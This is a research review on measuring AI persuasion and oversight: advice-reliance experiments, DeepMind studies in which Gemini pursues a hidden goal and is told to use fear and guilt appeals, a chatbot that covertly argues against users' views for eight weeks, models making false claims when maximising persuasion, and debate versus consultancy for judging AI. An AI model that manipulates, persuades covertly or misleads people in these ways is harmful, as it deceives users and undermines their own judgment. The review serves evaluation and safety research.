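*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who repeatedly ask the same AI system for advice learn how reliable it is. Participants answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and rated their confidence. They then discussed five of the questions with an AI assistant. In the main comparison, the assistant was either right on all of the first four questions or wrong on all four. On the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant's first answer.

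In the third experiment, only some participants, chosen at random, learned the correct answer after each discussion. The table shows how many people in each group of about 50 the assistant persuaded on the fifth question.

| Assistant's record on the first four questions | No feedback | Feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 38% | 67% |
| Always wrong | 48% | 21% |

These percentages are harm rates, though they are easy to misread as trust in good and bad advice. For the fifth question, Jones and colleagues chose the one that each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. The assistant then argued for the wrong answer, whatever its record, so everyone it persuaded gave up a right answer. With feedback, accuracy on that question fell from 100% to 33% if the assistant had a perfect record, a drop more than three times as large as the fall to 79% if it had always been wrong.

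Trusting an adviser who has just been right four times out of four is reasonable, even if the fifth piece of advice is wrong, so this result doesn't mean feedback made people's judgment worse. The same trust would have helped people who started with a wrong answer and heard the assistant argue for the right one. With feedback, people took the assistant's record into account. Without it, they didn't learn to distrust the unreliable assistant, but there is no good evidence that they preferred it, because the gap between 48% and 38% could be chance.

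These figures depend heavily on the choice of question. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the participant was especially unsure about, and about half the participants had it wrong. Their average confidence was just over 20%, compared with 95% in the third experiment. Without feedback, an assistant that had always been wrong persuaded 89% of people on questions they were unsure about and 48% on questions they were confident about.

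Some of that difference may reflect weakly held answers more than stronger influence. Jones and colleagues assume that someone with no confidence would switch half the time by chance and someone with complete confidence never would. On that assumption, people would switch by chance nearly 40% of the time on the uncertain questions and about 3% of the time on the confident ones. The assistant's success rate was about 50 percentage points above chance on the uncertain questions and 45 points above chance on the confident ones.

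The first experiment, in which everyone received feedback, shows the difference between counting and scoring most clearly. On the fifth question, 79% of people adopted the assistant's answer and average confidence rose from 21% to 76%, but accuracy fell from 51% to 47%. The assistant corrected 76% of the people who had been wrong and misled 82% of those who had been right, so the two effects almost cancelled.

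### Does the truth persuade better?

If true claims are easier to argue for, people who hear many AI persuaders might drift towards the truth even when some of the persuaders are wrong. The quiz seems to support this or contradict it, depending on the measure:

- Compliance with Claude was much higher for right answers than for wrong ones (88.6% against 45.7%), but most people would have chosen the right answers anyway.
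- Accuracy changed slightly more when Claude argued for wrong answers (15.1 points against 12.2), but more people were available to mislead than to correct.
- Claude's gain of 12.2 points is 41% of the 29.8% of answers that would have been wrong without it. Its loss of 15.1 points is only 22% of the 70.2% that would have been right.

The last comparison is the fairest, because it accounts for how many answers could change in each direction. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses a similar calculation, case by case, for studies that didn't record people's first answers. It suggests that people are more easily persuaded toward correct answers than away from them, but people who would have been wrong were probably less sure of themselves, and unsure people are easier to persuade.

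Jones and colleagues combined 677 conversations from their four experiments. In each conversation, an AI disagreed with the participant, and the AI's record gave no clue to whether it was right this time. The AI persuaded 81% of people when it argued for the truth and 71% when it argued for a falsehood. The estimated gap was about 1 point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and about 17 points for people who were 90% confident. People who were right were much harder to persuade if they were confident, but confidence made less difference among people who were wrong.

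The advantage also seems to depend on people hearing an argument. On early questions in the third experiment, without feedback, the AI persuaded 81% of people when it argued for true answers and 48% when it argued for false ones. When it only stated an answer, it persuaded 25% with true answers and 32% with false ones. True answers weren't more convincing on their own, so people were apparently noticing weaknesses in the arguments for false ones.

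These combined analyses are exploratory, and the overall advantage narrowly lost statistical significance when the researchers removed conversations in which the AI had abandoned its position. Removing them may bias the comparison against the truth, since an AI is more likely to give up when a participant argues well. The link with confidence remained after the removal.

The conspiracy experiments fit the same pattern. Their participants were all unsure at the start, and arguing for true and false positions moved average belief by similar amounts. Truth had its clearest advantage in what people would say publicly. In the experiment with the newer models, the share willing to post in support of their theory fell by 23.9 points after the AI argued against it. When the AI argued for the theory, none of the four models significantly increased that share. People may be more careful about what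 they post than about what they privately find plausible.

True answers may have less of an advantage over false ones when the persuader is better. In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time with true answers and 33% with false ones on the last question. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a smaller gap, though the difference between the two gaps could be due to chance. Human persuaders did worst when they had to argue for a false answer after choosing the right one themselves, so they may have struggled partly because they were lying.

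Overall, the evidence suggests that truth has a modest advantage among people who have good reason to be confident. This offers limited protection, because people often ask for advice on subjects they know little about. Confidence was also a poor guide to knowledge on the questions Jones and colleagues used, which they chose to be difficult. Of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence, 45% were wrong.

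Noticing a bad argument doesn't necessarily make people distrust its source either. Without feedback, participants in Jones and colleagues' study often resisted false answers on the early questions but were no more sceptical of the assistant on the last one. Liu and colleagues found more learning. Compliance with Claude's arguments for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while compliance with its arguments for right answers didn't fall significantly. Many of the quiz questions were easy, which may have made it obvious when Claude was wrong.

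### Following advice more without deciding better

In research on AI advice, appropriate reliance means following the advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies that tried to measure this. Some reported how often people agreed with the AI or switched to its answer. Neither figure shows whether following the AI was a good decision.

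Two other measures use only cases in which the person and the AI initially disagree and one of them is right. Relative AI reliance is the share of people who switch to the right answer when they were wrong and the AI is right. Relative self-reliance is the share who keep the right answer when they were right and the AI is wrong. The first is a recovery rate, and the second is 100% minus a harm rate. Someone who always follows the AI scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second.

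*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) shows why an evaluator needs to count both changes toward the right answer and changes toward the wrong one. In the study, 240 people judged whether used cars were reasonably priced, with advice from an AI that was right on 75% of the listings. One group saw only the AI's overall verdict. Another also saw its separate verdicts on the photographs and the specifications, with an explanation of each.

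| | Overall verdict only | Fullest display |
|---|---|---|
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Rejected wrong advice | 43.8% | 35.4% |
| Correct decisions | 61.8% | 66.9% |

People shown the fullest display made more correct decisions, but mainly because they agreed with the AI more often. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong advice, measured by *d*′, hardly changed. It was 0.31 with the verdict alone and 0.38 with the fullest display, counting accepted right advice as hits and accepted wrong advice as false alarms.

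Agreeing with the AI more often raised accuracy because the AI was usually right. If it had been right on only 40% of the listings, the same two shifts in behaviour would have lowered accuracy by about 1 point. Participants who followed all of the AI's advice would have been right 75% of the time, more often than either group was. The accuracy gain is real, but it isn't evidence that the display would help people who use a less accurate AI.

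The separate verdicts mattered mostly when they agreed. People then followed the advice more, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the AI was right equally often whether or not its verdicts agreed. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) found that people with a panel of three AI advisers agreed with the advice and switched to it more often when the advisers were unanimous, but their decisions were more accurate only on some tasks.

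An AI can also lead people to answer when they would do better to admit they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), participants with no money at stake answered more questions with AI advice than without it, but were right only about a third as often. Counting only the questions answered would make the advice look helpful.

When the researchers paid for accuracy, participants sought the AI's advice less and gave more accurate answers. Liu and colleagues rewarded accurate quiz takers, but Jones and colleagues didn't pay for right answers, so the persuasion rates Jones and colleagues measured may be higher than if people had something to lose by being wrong.

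## Persuading people on questions without an answer key

In the quiz and conspiracy experiments, researchers knew or could check which answers were true. There is no answer key for how a country should tax housing, whom to vote for or how much to give to charity. People disagree about these questions partly because they want different things. Experiments on such questions therefore usually report how far opinion moved, how many people changed sides or how much money people gave.

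### The case for counting influence

A safety evaluator often wants to know how much influence a system could exert if someone misused it to promote views of their choosing. Suppose a chatbot could win over 5 in every 100 voters for either of two candidates. Whoever controlled it could decide a close election. An evaluator can recognise that danger without knowing which candidate would govern better, but couldn't test for it if every question needed an answer key.

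It also matters who holds the influence. Hackenburg and colleagues, whose 2026 study compared AI with champion debaters, point out that developers could tilt public contests by deciding which positions their models will argue for. That would give a few companies unusual power over public decisions even if they favoured sensible policies.

A count of belief changes can't show whether the people who changed their minds were misled, harmed or better informed. Someone whose support for a rent cap falls from 60 to 40 may have learned a true fact about rent caps or believed an invented one, and the record is the same in both cases.

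In some studies, an AI argues for a policy with some people and against it with others. If both groups move toward the side they heard, the two shifts can't both be improvements for people who want the same things. The AI can evidently persuade people whichever side is right, but counting the changes doesn't show which ones were mistakes.

### Google DeepMind's manipulation studies

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine studies with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Participants rated a public policy, divided money between two funds or chose between two health supplements. They answered again after either talking to Gemini 3 Pro for at least five turns or reading static cards. Both the model's arguments and the cards were one-sided.

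The AI had a hidden goal in both of its conditions. In one, it was also instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, and in the other it was instructed not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation.

The researchers counted strengthened beliefs as well as flips across the midpoint. A belief counted as strengthened if the person started exactly at the midpoint or on the side that the AI or the cards argued for, and then moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. The percentages in the table come from the published counts. The odds ratios are for the AI with instructions to manipulate, relative to the cards.

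| Outcome | Cards | AI with a goal only | AI told to manipulate | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped, policy | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Flipped, finance | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
| Flipped, health | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Strengthened, policy | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Strengthened, finance | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
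| Strengthened, health | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |

Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the AI was most effective in finance and least effective in health, but that ranking depends heavily on the cards it was compared with. Finance had the largest odds ratio, 4.76, even though it had the smallest share of strengthened beliefs among people who talked to the manipulative AI (49%). The ratio is large because the finance cards strengthened only 17% of beliefs. The health cards, which looked like reviews from a focus group, strengthened 58%. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that more effective cards could explain part of the difference between subjects.

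Telling the AI to manipulate people changed its tactics more than its results. In the policy conversations, 30.3% of its messages contained at least one manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only a goal. But the difference in flips (49% versus 46%) was small enough to be chance. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with fewer changes of belief, perhaps because the AI used them on people who were already resisting.

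Some people also acted on their new views. In finance, 62% of those who talked to the manipulative AI staked an extra bonus on their chosen investment, compared with 52% of those who read cards. People who discussed policy with it were more willing to sign a petition that matched its goal, but its effect on donations was not statistically significant. In health, it had no statistically significant effect on whether people chose to consult an adviser or to pay for a trial of the supplement.

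Akbulut and colleagues call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because ordinary persuasion could have produced some of the changes. They also use it as a proxy for harmful outcomes, which is harder to justify. A change shows that the AI had influence, but someone it persuades to move savings into a steadier fund may be better off.

The researchers couldn't score accuracy in finance or health because they had invented the funds and supplements. Participants in the UK and US read that one fund might gain 8% in a good year and lose 2% in a bad one, while the other might gain or lose 25% or more. They had to choose the split between the funds that would earn the most over five years, but nobody told them how likely good years were.

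Because the funds were invented, the instructions could have stated the chance of a good year, which would have made scoring possible. If that chance had been 50%, the steadier fund would have returned 3% a year on average and the riskier one about zero. Each move towards the riskier fund would have been a measurable mistake for someone trying to maximise profit.

### From an odds ratio to a safety threshold

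Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to the Frontier Safety Framework, its rules for severe risks from its most capable models. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) quotes the definition, which covers models that someone could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviors" in high-stakes settings.

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) explains how test results lead to decisions. For each risk, the company defines a critical capability level, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Evaluators run early-warning tests and set an alert threshold meant to flag a model before it reaches that level. If a model crosses the threshold, Google assesses it more closely and makes a response plan. The plan may add safeguards or, if the model still seems far from the critical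 level, change the alert threshold. Before externally releasing a model that has reached the critical level for misuse, Google must judge the remaining risk acceptable, aided by a safety case (a structured argument that the safeguards are adequate).

Akbulut and colleagues describe the methods behind the manipulation results that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro, so their odds ratios are the kind of evidence this process uses. Google DeepMind (2026) still describes the manipulation level as exploratory. An alert threshold can also draw on expert judgement, which is sensible here because an odds ratio from a single session doesn't measure how many people a misuser could reach or how long the effects would last. Whether a model could cause large-scale harm depends on both. The ratio also depends on the cards, so comparing it across model versions requires the same cards and similar participants.

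Akbulut and colleagues cite public documents from three other developers, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic, that touch on manipulation or related ideas. Meta's is the model card for Llama 3. OpenAI's 2025 Model Spec sets out how its models should behave but doesn't measure persuasion. A 2024 Anthropic study measured how far arguments changed people's agreement with policy claims, but not whether those changes were improvements. Noels and colleagues report that arguments from Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most advanced model, were about as persuasive in that study as human-written ones.

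### More persuasive models and less accurate claims

Researchers can check a persuader's factual claims even when the policy question has no right answer. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 19 models argued with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. An AI model with web access then rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. Its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample.

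Models were most persuasive when instructed to supply facts and evidence. This instruction moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a model told only to be as persuasive as it could. But it also made some models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, 62% of claims were accurate under this instruction and 78% under the others. That version was also 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 points lower.

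False claims may be a by-product of persuasive methods rather than the reason they work. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The number of claims mattered more. A model that tries to supply many facts quickly may make more mistakes.

The percentages also don't show how much true information people received. In the conditions designed for maximum persuasion, the AI made 22.1 checkable claims per conversation, of which 29.7% were inaccurate. The overall averages were 5.6 claims and 16.0%. People in the maximum-persuasion conditions therefore received about 6.6 false claims per conversation, compared with 0.9 overall, but also about 15.5 accurate claims, compared with 4.7.

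None of this shows what listeners believed afterwards. They may have rejected a false claim or already known a true one. True claims can also mislead, as they did in the conspiracy experiments. To measure how accurate listeners' beliefs are, researchers would have to ask them about the claims before and after the conversation.

The later study with debaters suggests that listeners are poor judges of whether what they hear is accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.05) between the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate and whether people felt the persuader had lied or made things up. Inaccurate claims were associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as strongly as accurate claims were.

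### Debaters, fundraisers and a follow-up months later

The same study helps explain why AI moved opinion further than champion debaters. Unrestricted, the AI wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. After the debaters practised against the AI and studied its methods, it still beat them by 4.1 points. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared.

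Counting actions can be more informative than counting opinions, because acting requires people to give something up. In the final experiment, people received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something else, talking to AI increased the average donation by 21p, about three times the increase from talking to a professional fundraiser (about 7p). But there is no answer key for how much of the pound a person should have given, so this result also measures influence rather than whether people made better decisions.

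Most of the influence didn't last. In September 2026, the researchers asked 2,782 people about the same policies again, 5 to 10 months after the conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. A separate follow-up found no detectable effect on donations after about four and a half months. In the 2025 experiments, by comparison, 36–42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month.

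The effect on an election would therefore depend on how soon before the vote the conversations took place. A change in belief that fades wasn't necessarily a mistake, though, because people can forget good arguments as well as bad ones.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

These experiments guarantee that a persuasive conversation takes place. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when that conversation has to arise naturally. They built a chatbot for everyday use, and 3,160 US registered voters used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some voters used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the topic could come up without arousing suspicion. Others used an ordinary version, and some of that group had one openly persuasive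 conversation at the end.

| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% interval | 0.00 to 0.07 | 0.31 to 0.41 |
| Shift in a hypothetical vote on $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |

The covert effect was only just statistically significant, and the 1-point shift in the hypothetical vote could easily be chance.

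The effect was small partly because the topic seldom came up, even though the researchers had chosen one that fits many everyday discussions about work and money. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations. After five weeks, only a third of the people assigned to covert persuasion had seen a mention, so the researchers added an economics news story and suggested conversation topics. Even so, 40% of the group never saw a mention.

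Low exposure explains only part of the gap between the covert and open conversations. Assignment to the covert version raised the share of people who saw the intended argument by 51 percentage points. If the chatbot affected only those people, its average effect on them was about 0.034 / 0.51 = 0.07 standard deviations, a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words about basic income per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

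Timing probably widened the gap too. The researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately, but many of the covert mentions had come days or weeks earlier, so their effects had time to fade. Among people whose conversations had offered an opening for a covert mention in the last 24 hours, the estimated effect on those who received one was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the open conversation's effect. Velez and colleagues caution against reading this comparison as causal, because people's own behaviour determined who was in the group. But it suggests that the tenfold difference is partly due to measuring the covert mentions' effects later.

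A survey experiment measures how much influence an AI has once it is in a persuasive conversation. To estimate real-world influence, a safety evaluator also needs to know how many such conversations take place. Velez and colleagues cite an Anthropic analysis that found elections or voting came up in about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections.

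A determined company could argue harder or more often than this chatbot did, but more people would probably notice. Even the restrained version led users to rate the chatbot as slightly more biased and made them less willing to recommend it. Covert persuasion could still do harm despite the small effect, since a 1-point shift could decide a close vote.

### Testing what people know

Opinions often rest on factual beliefs, many of which have an answer key. Researchers studying basic income could ask participants what trials found about employment, or how much it would cost to pay every adult $1,500 a month. They should include both true and false statements that support each side, as the study of climate disinformation did.

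Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search*, took this approach. They asked 1,147 UK residents how far they agreed with true and false statements about climate change, immigration, criminal justice and COVID-19 policy. Each person researched two of the topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, then rated the statements again. Ratings on the other two topics showed how answers changed without research.

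Research increased belief in true statements and reduced belief in false ones. In the study's statistical model, doing research widened the gap between these beliefs by 0.26, and using AI instead of search added only 0.02 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.13). People took about 18 minutes with AI and 20 with search.

On the topics they researched, people also came to agree more with progressive views and less with conservative ones, by similar amounts whether they used AI or search. Researchers who recorded only this shift could have presented it as evidence of political influence. The knowledge scores show that people became better informed, but not that the new knowledge changed their opinions or that the new opinions were better.

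In a second experiment, with 1,711 people, Luettgau and colleagues told GPT-4o either to argue for a randomly chosen side or to support whatever the user already believed. Knowledge rose about as much as it did with the standard model, but this doesn't rule out that the AI made people more partisan about the facts. Suppose a persuasive AI makes people more willing to believe every statement that helps its side, true or false, and less willing to believe every statement that helps the other side. If the statements are balanced, the average gap between belief in true and false statements doesn't change. Separate results for the statements that helped and hurt the AI's side would show whether this happened.

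Other experiments compare AI with ordinary research. In *AI chatbots and political learning*, Taylor and Richey tested people on US crime rates and vaccine safety. ChatGPT users learned more than people with no outside help, but about as much as people who used Google.

Asking people how much they learned is a poor substitute for testing them. In *Learn, Explore and Reflect by Chatting* (2025), users of a chatbot that gives voting advice largely agreed that they understood the political landscape better, with a median rating of 5 out of 7. People who used AI chatbots daily had more than twice the odds of reporting a larger gain, compared with those who rarely or never used one. They may have learned more or just liked chatbots more. Self-ratings can't show which, because false claims were strongly associated with a feeling of learning in the study of debaters.

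### Confidence and second thoughts

Knowledge tests can also measure confidence. People who expect to answer eight of ten questions correctly but get only five right are overconfident. A conversation that raises their expectation to nine without improving their answers makes their calibration worse. *Learning Through Dialogue* (2026) measures political knowledge and confidence separately, which makes it possible to detect such a change.

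Ash, Galletta and Opocher tested BallotBot, a chatbot that could draw on California's official voter guide for the November 2024 ballot measures. BallotBot users answered in-depth questions better and were less overconfident than people who had an ordinary digital guide. Measuring these outcomes does not require judging how anyone should have voted.

For the part of an opinion that depends on values, an evaluator can check whether people still hold the new view after hearing the other side. The order matters because the most recent argument may have an advantage. Suppose average support for a policy rises from 40 to 55 after an AI argues for it, then falls to 43 after people read the best case against it. A second group, also starting at 40, reads the case against first, then talks to the AI, and ends at 52. The average of the two final scores is 47.5, so half of the original 15-point rise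 remains after people hear both sides.

A similar check would suit the DeepMind policy studies, whose participants gave their final answers before the debriefing. Researchers could tell participants about the AI's hidden goal and then ask about the policy again. People who kept their new view would at least be doing so with knowledge of that goal. The check would work less well for the invented funds, because a full debriefing also reveals that the funds don't exist.

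Tests of rationality that need no answer key can add evidence about whether people changed their views too much. But people can be consistent, hear both sides and still settle on a view that rests on a false belief, so questions about the underlying facts are worth including even when the main question is about values.

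## Debate before a judge and debate among models

In most of the persuasion experiments, people heard from one adviser and nobody pointed out its mistakes. Debate adds an opponent who can point them out. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise AI systems, with the judge's verdict as a training reward.

The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, a system trained to win should learn to defend true answers and expose false ones. Otherwise, the same training could produce systems that are good at winning with false answers. Because the developer needs the judge to be right, an evaluator has to measure the judge's accuracy as well as the debater's win rate.

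In debate among models, which has no judge, a majority vote usually decides the group's answer.

### Win rate and judge accuracy

A debater's win rate is the share of its debates in which the judge picks its answer. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) averages this rate over both assignments of sides, because some answers are easier to defend. Win rate is a count measure, like the compliance rate in a persuasion study, and can be calculated without an answer key. Judge accuracy is the share of debates in which the judge picks the right answer.

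Suppose a debater argues for the right answer in half of its debates. It wins a share *R* of those, and a share *W* of the debates in which it argues for the wrong answer. The judge is right when the debater wins with the right answer or loses with the wrong one, so:

- Win rate = (*R* + *W*) / 2.
- Judge accuracy = ½ + (*R* − *W*) / 2.

Here are two invented debaters.

| | Wins with the right answer | Wins with the wrong answer | Win rate | Judge accuracy |
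|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debater A | 90% | 70% | 80% | 60% |
| Debater B | 85% | 25% | 55% | 80% |

A tournament would rank A first, but judges are right far more often in B's debates.

The same formulas apply to consultancy, where a single consultant argues for an assigned answer. With no opponent, the consultant's win rate can rise to 100%, meaning the judge always agrees. If the assigned answer is correct half the time, the judge is then right only half the time, and even at a 90% win rate, judge accuracy can't exceed 60%. In a debate, one side's win is the other's loss, so the average win rate stays at 50% however persuasive both sides become, which leaves room for accuracy to rise.

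### Do more persuasive debaters help the judge?

Khan and colleagues tested this with hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories. Only the debaters could read the story, but the judge saw quotations that a program had checked against the text. After three rounds, the judge chose between two answers.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
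| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Khan and colleagues then compared 20 debaters of differing strength. They made some more persuasive by generating several arguments and having another model pick the one most likely to convince a judge. Debaters with higher win rates gained more from defending the right answer, and their judges were more accurate. When the researchers made consultants more persuasive in the same way, judges became less accurate.

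On these questions, a debater's win rate was a useful guide to the judge's accuracy, perhaps for two reasons. Persuasiveness depended most on the underlying model, and a stronger model may also understand the story better. Checking quotations also made it harder for debaters to invent evidence for a wrong answer.

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, used model judges on nine kinds of task, including maths, logic and science. The judges were more accurate with debate than with consultancy on all nine. But debate clearly improved on a judge answering alone only when the debaters had a text the judge couldn't see, and even then it was no better than showing the judge the text. On the other tasks, debate gave weaker judges little or no advantage. Stronger debaters still made judges more accurate, but by less than in the earlier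 study.

Kenton and colleagues also point out that consultancy is easy to beat, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. They also let the AI choose which answer to defend. When it had no opponent, judges found it equally convincing whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. When it had an opponent, judges were much better at rejecting wrong choices and slightly worse at accepting right ones. So whether adding an opponent makes verdicts more accurate overall depends on how often the AI chooses correctly.

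Some debate studies measure only wins. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, four models debated 145 scenarios with no answer key, most of them moral dilemmas. Models won more often when they defended the position they had favoured beforehand. The paper takes this as support for the idea that lying is harder than refuting a lie. But a model that favours a false answer would have the same advantage when defending it, so the result doesn't show that judges would find the truth. Speaking order also affected win rates, with the judge favouring the second speaker in nearly every pairing when the debaters took turns.

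### COVID-19 claims, scored both ways

Rahman and colleagues also recruited sceptical judges, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks didn't work. These judges changed their answer after consultancy in 34.8% of sessions, and their accuracy rose by 5.0 points. The changes were therefore helpful in (34.8 + 5.0) / 2 = 19.9% of sessions and harmful in 14.9%. The table compares these judges with those who held mainstream views.

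| | Mainstream, consultancy | Mainstream, debate | Sceptical, consultancy | Sceptical, debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 63.4% | 64.2% | 59.3% | 62.0% |
| Answers changed | 38.3% | 24.1% | 34.8% | 28.2% |
| Wrong → right | 15.4% | 15.5% | 19.9% | 17.6% |
| Right → wrong | 22.9% | 8.6% | 14.9% | 10.6% |
| Right at the end | 55.9% | 71.1% | 64.3% | 69.0% |

Consultancy changed more minds than debate did in both groups. Among mainstream judges, the extra changes were almost all harmful. These judges gave up 36% of their right answers after consultancy and 13% after debate.

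Sceptical judges improved after both debate and consultancy. They were 4.7 points more accurate after debate than after consultancy, but this difference could be due to chance. Rahman and colleagues also tested whether debate's advantage differed between the two groups of judges and found no statistically significant difference. The strongest evidence comes from the two groups combined, where accuracy was 70.1% after debate and 60.0% after consultancy.

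Debate and consultancy differ more in Brier score than in accuracy. Across all judges, the average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 with debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 with consultancy. Accuracy fell by only about one point with consultancy, so misplaced confidence accounts for much of the worse score. Mainstream judges who were wrong both before and after consultancy became 20.0 points more confident, compared with 9.9 points for those who were wrong both before and after debate.

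Not every change under consultancy resulted from persuasion. In 225 sessions, the consultant defended the answer the judge already held, and in 31 of these the judge dropped it anyway. Those 31 were almost a fifth of all changes under consultancy.

Debate's advantage over a single consultant also depends on how often the consultant is right. Accuracy rose by about 22 points when the consultant argued for the right answer and fell by about 23 when it argued for the wrong one. At those rates, a consultant that was right about 67% of the time would have matched debate's gain of 6.9 points, and a more reliable one would have beaten it. The study supports using debate when an adviser may well be misleading people, which is the case that matters most for supervision, but it doesn't show that two debaters are better than one adviser who is usually right.

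The order of the sessions and the choice of judges also weaken the comparison. The consultancy sessions came first, and the researchers then chose 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges therefore had more practice and may have been harder to mislead. Starting accuracy was similar in the two conditions, but the debate judges may still have weighed the arguments more carefully.

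### A second study of human judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by having each person judge only one session. The debaters and consultants were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and the claims concerned ten scientific and technological developments. About half the judges started with a false general belief about the topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft had never existed.

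| | Consultancy (80 people) | Debate (92 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Right at first | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Answers changed | 42.5% | 25.0% |
| Wrong → right | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Right → wrong | 22.5% | 4.3% |
| Right at the end | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Average confidence, before and after | 57% → 73% | 58% → 68% |

The pattern closely resembles the one among Rahman and colleagues' mainstream judges. Both interventions corrected about a fifth of all answers, but consultancy also led 18 people to abandon a right answer, compared with 4 for debate. Consultancy raised confidence more than debate did, while accuracy fell.

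The debate group's low starting point accounts for part of its gain. With two options, switching a quarter of the answers at random would raise accuracy from 41.3% to about 46%, but the actual rise was much larger, at 16.3 points. The groups were small enough that the 9-point difference in final accuracy between debate and consultancy could be due to chance, so the evidence about harmful changes is stronger than the evidence about final accuracy. The answer key is also less reliable than Rahman and colleagues', because the researchers wrote the claims and no subject experts checked them.

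### When an average hides opposite movements

Carro and colleagues had models judge the same debates, with mixed results.

| Model judge | Right before debate | Right after debate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the changes for GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, were statistically significant. Most of these models probably knew the relevant facts already, so debate could add little and could turn many right answers into wrong ones. By contrast, Khan and colleagues' judges had no access to the story and started near chance. This explanation fits a finding by Elasky and colleagues (2026), cited by Carro and colleagues, that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

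Carro and colleagues instructed half of the model judges to hold the false general belief about the topic, so that they would start out wrong, and the other half to hold the true one. The table shows the results for Claude Sonnet 4.

| Belief given to the judge | Accuracy, debate | Accuracy, consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| True | 91.4% → 93.4% | 92% → 75% |
| False | 13.1% → 8.1% | 11% → 21% |
| Average | 52.3% → 50.8% | 51.5% → 48% |

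Debate pushed each group further towards the side it started on, while consultancy pulled both groups towards the middle, so the averages changed little in either case. The consultancy result is what one would expect if judges often go along with a consultant that argues for each side equally often. GPT-5.2 is a more extreme case. Its average rose by 1 point after debate, but accuracy fell from 16.7% to 5.6% among judges given the false belief.

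These judges may have been playing a role as much as revising a belief. The prompt told them to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change it if the debate gave them strong reasons. A model that prioritized the first instruction would look closed-minded.

### Panels and their minorities

Some of the judges then discussed the debate in panels. In three-member panels made up entirely of Claude Sonnet 4, the debate had again moved judges towards their assigned side, and the discussion moved them back.

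| Belief given to the judge | Before debate | After debate | After discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 91.2% | 97.1% | 84.7% |
| False | 10.9% | 3.9% | 15.3% |

Average accuracy after discussion was about 50%, almost the same as before it, although each group had moved by more than 11 points. The judges were conforming to the rest of their panel. Judges in the minority changed their answer 25.1% of the time, and those in the majority 8.2%. When the panel had to reach a consensus, those rates were 53.8% and 5.1%, and the accuracy of the panel's answer fell from 49.0% to 44.0%.

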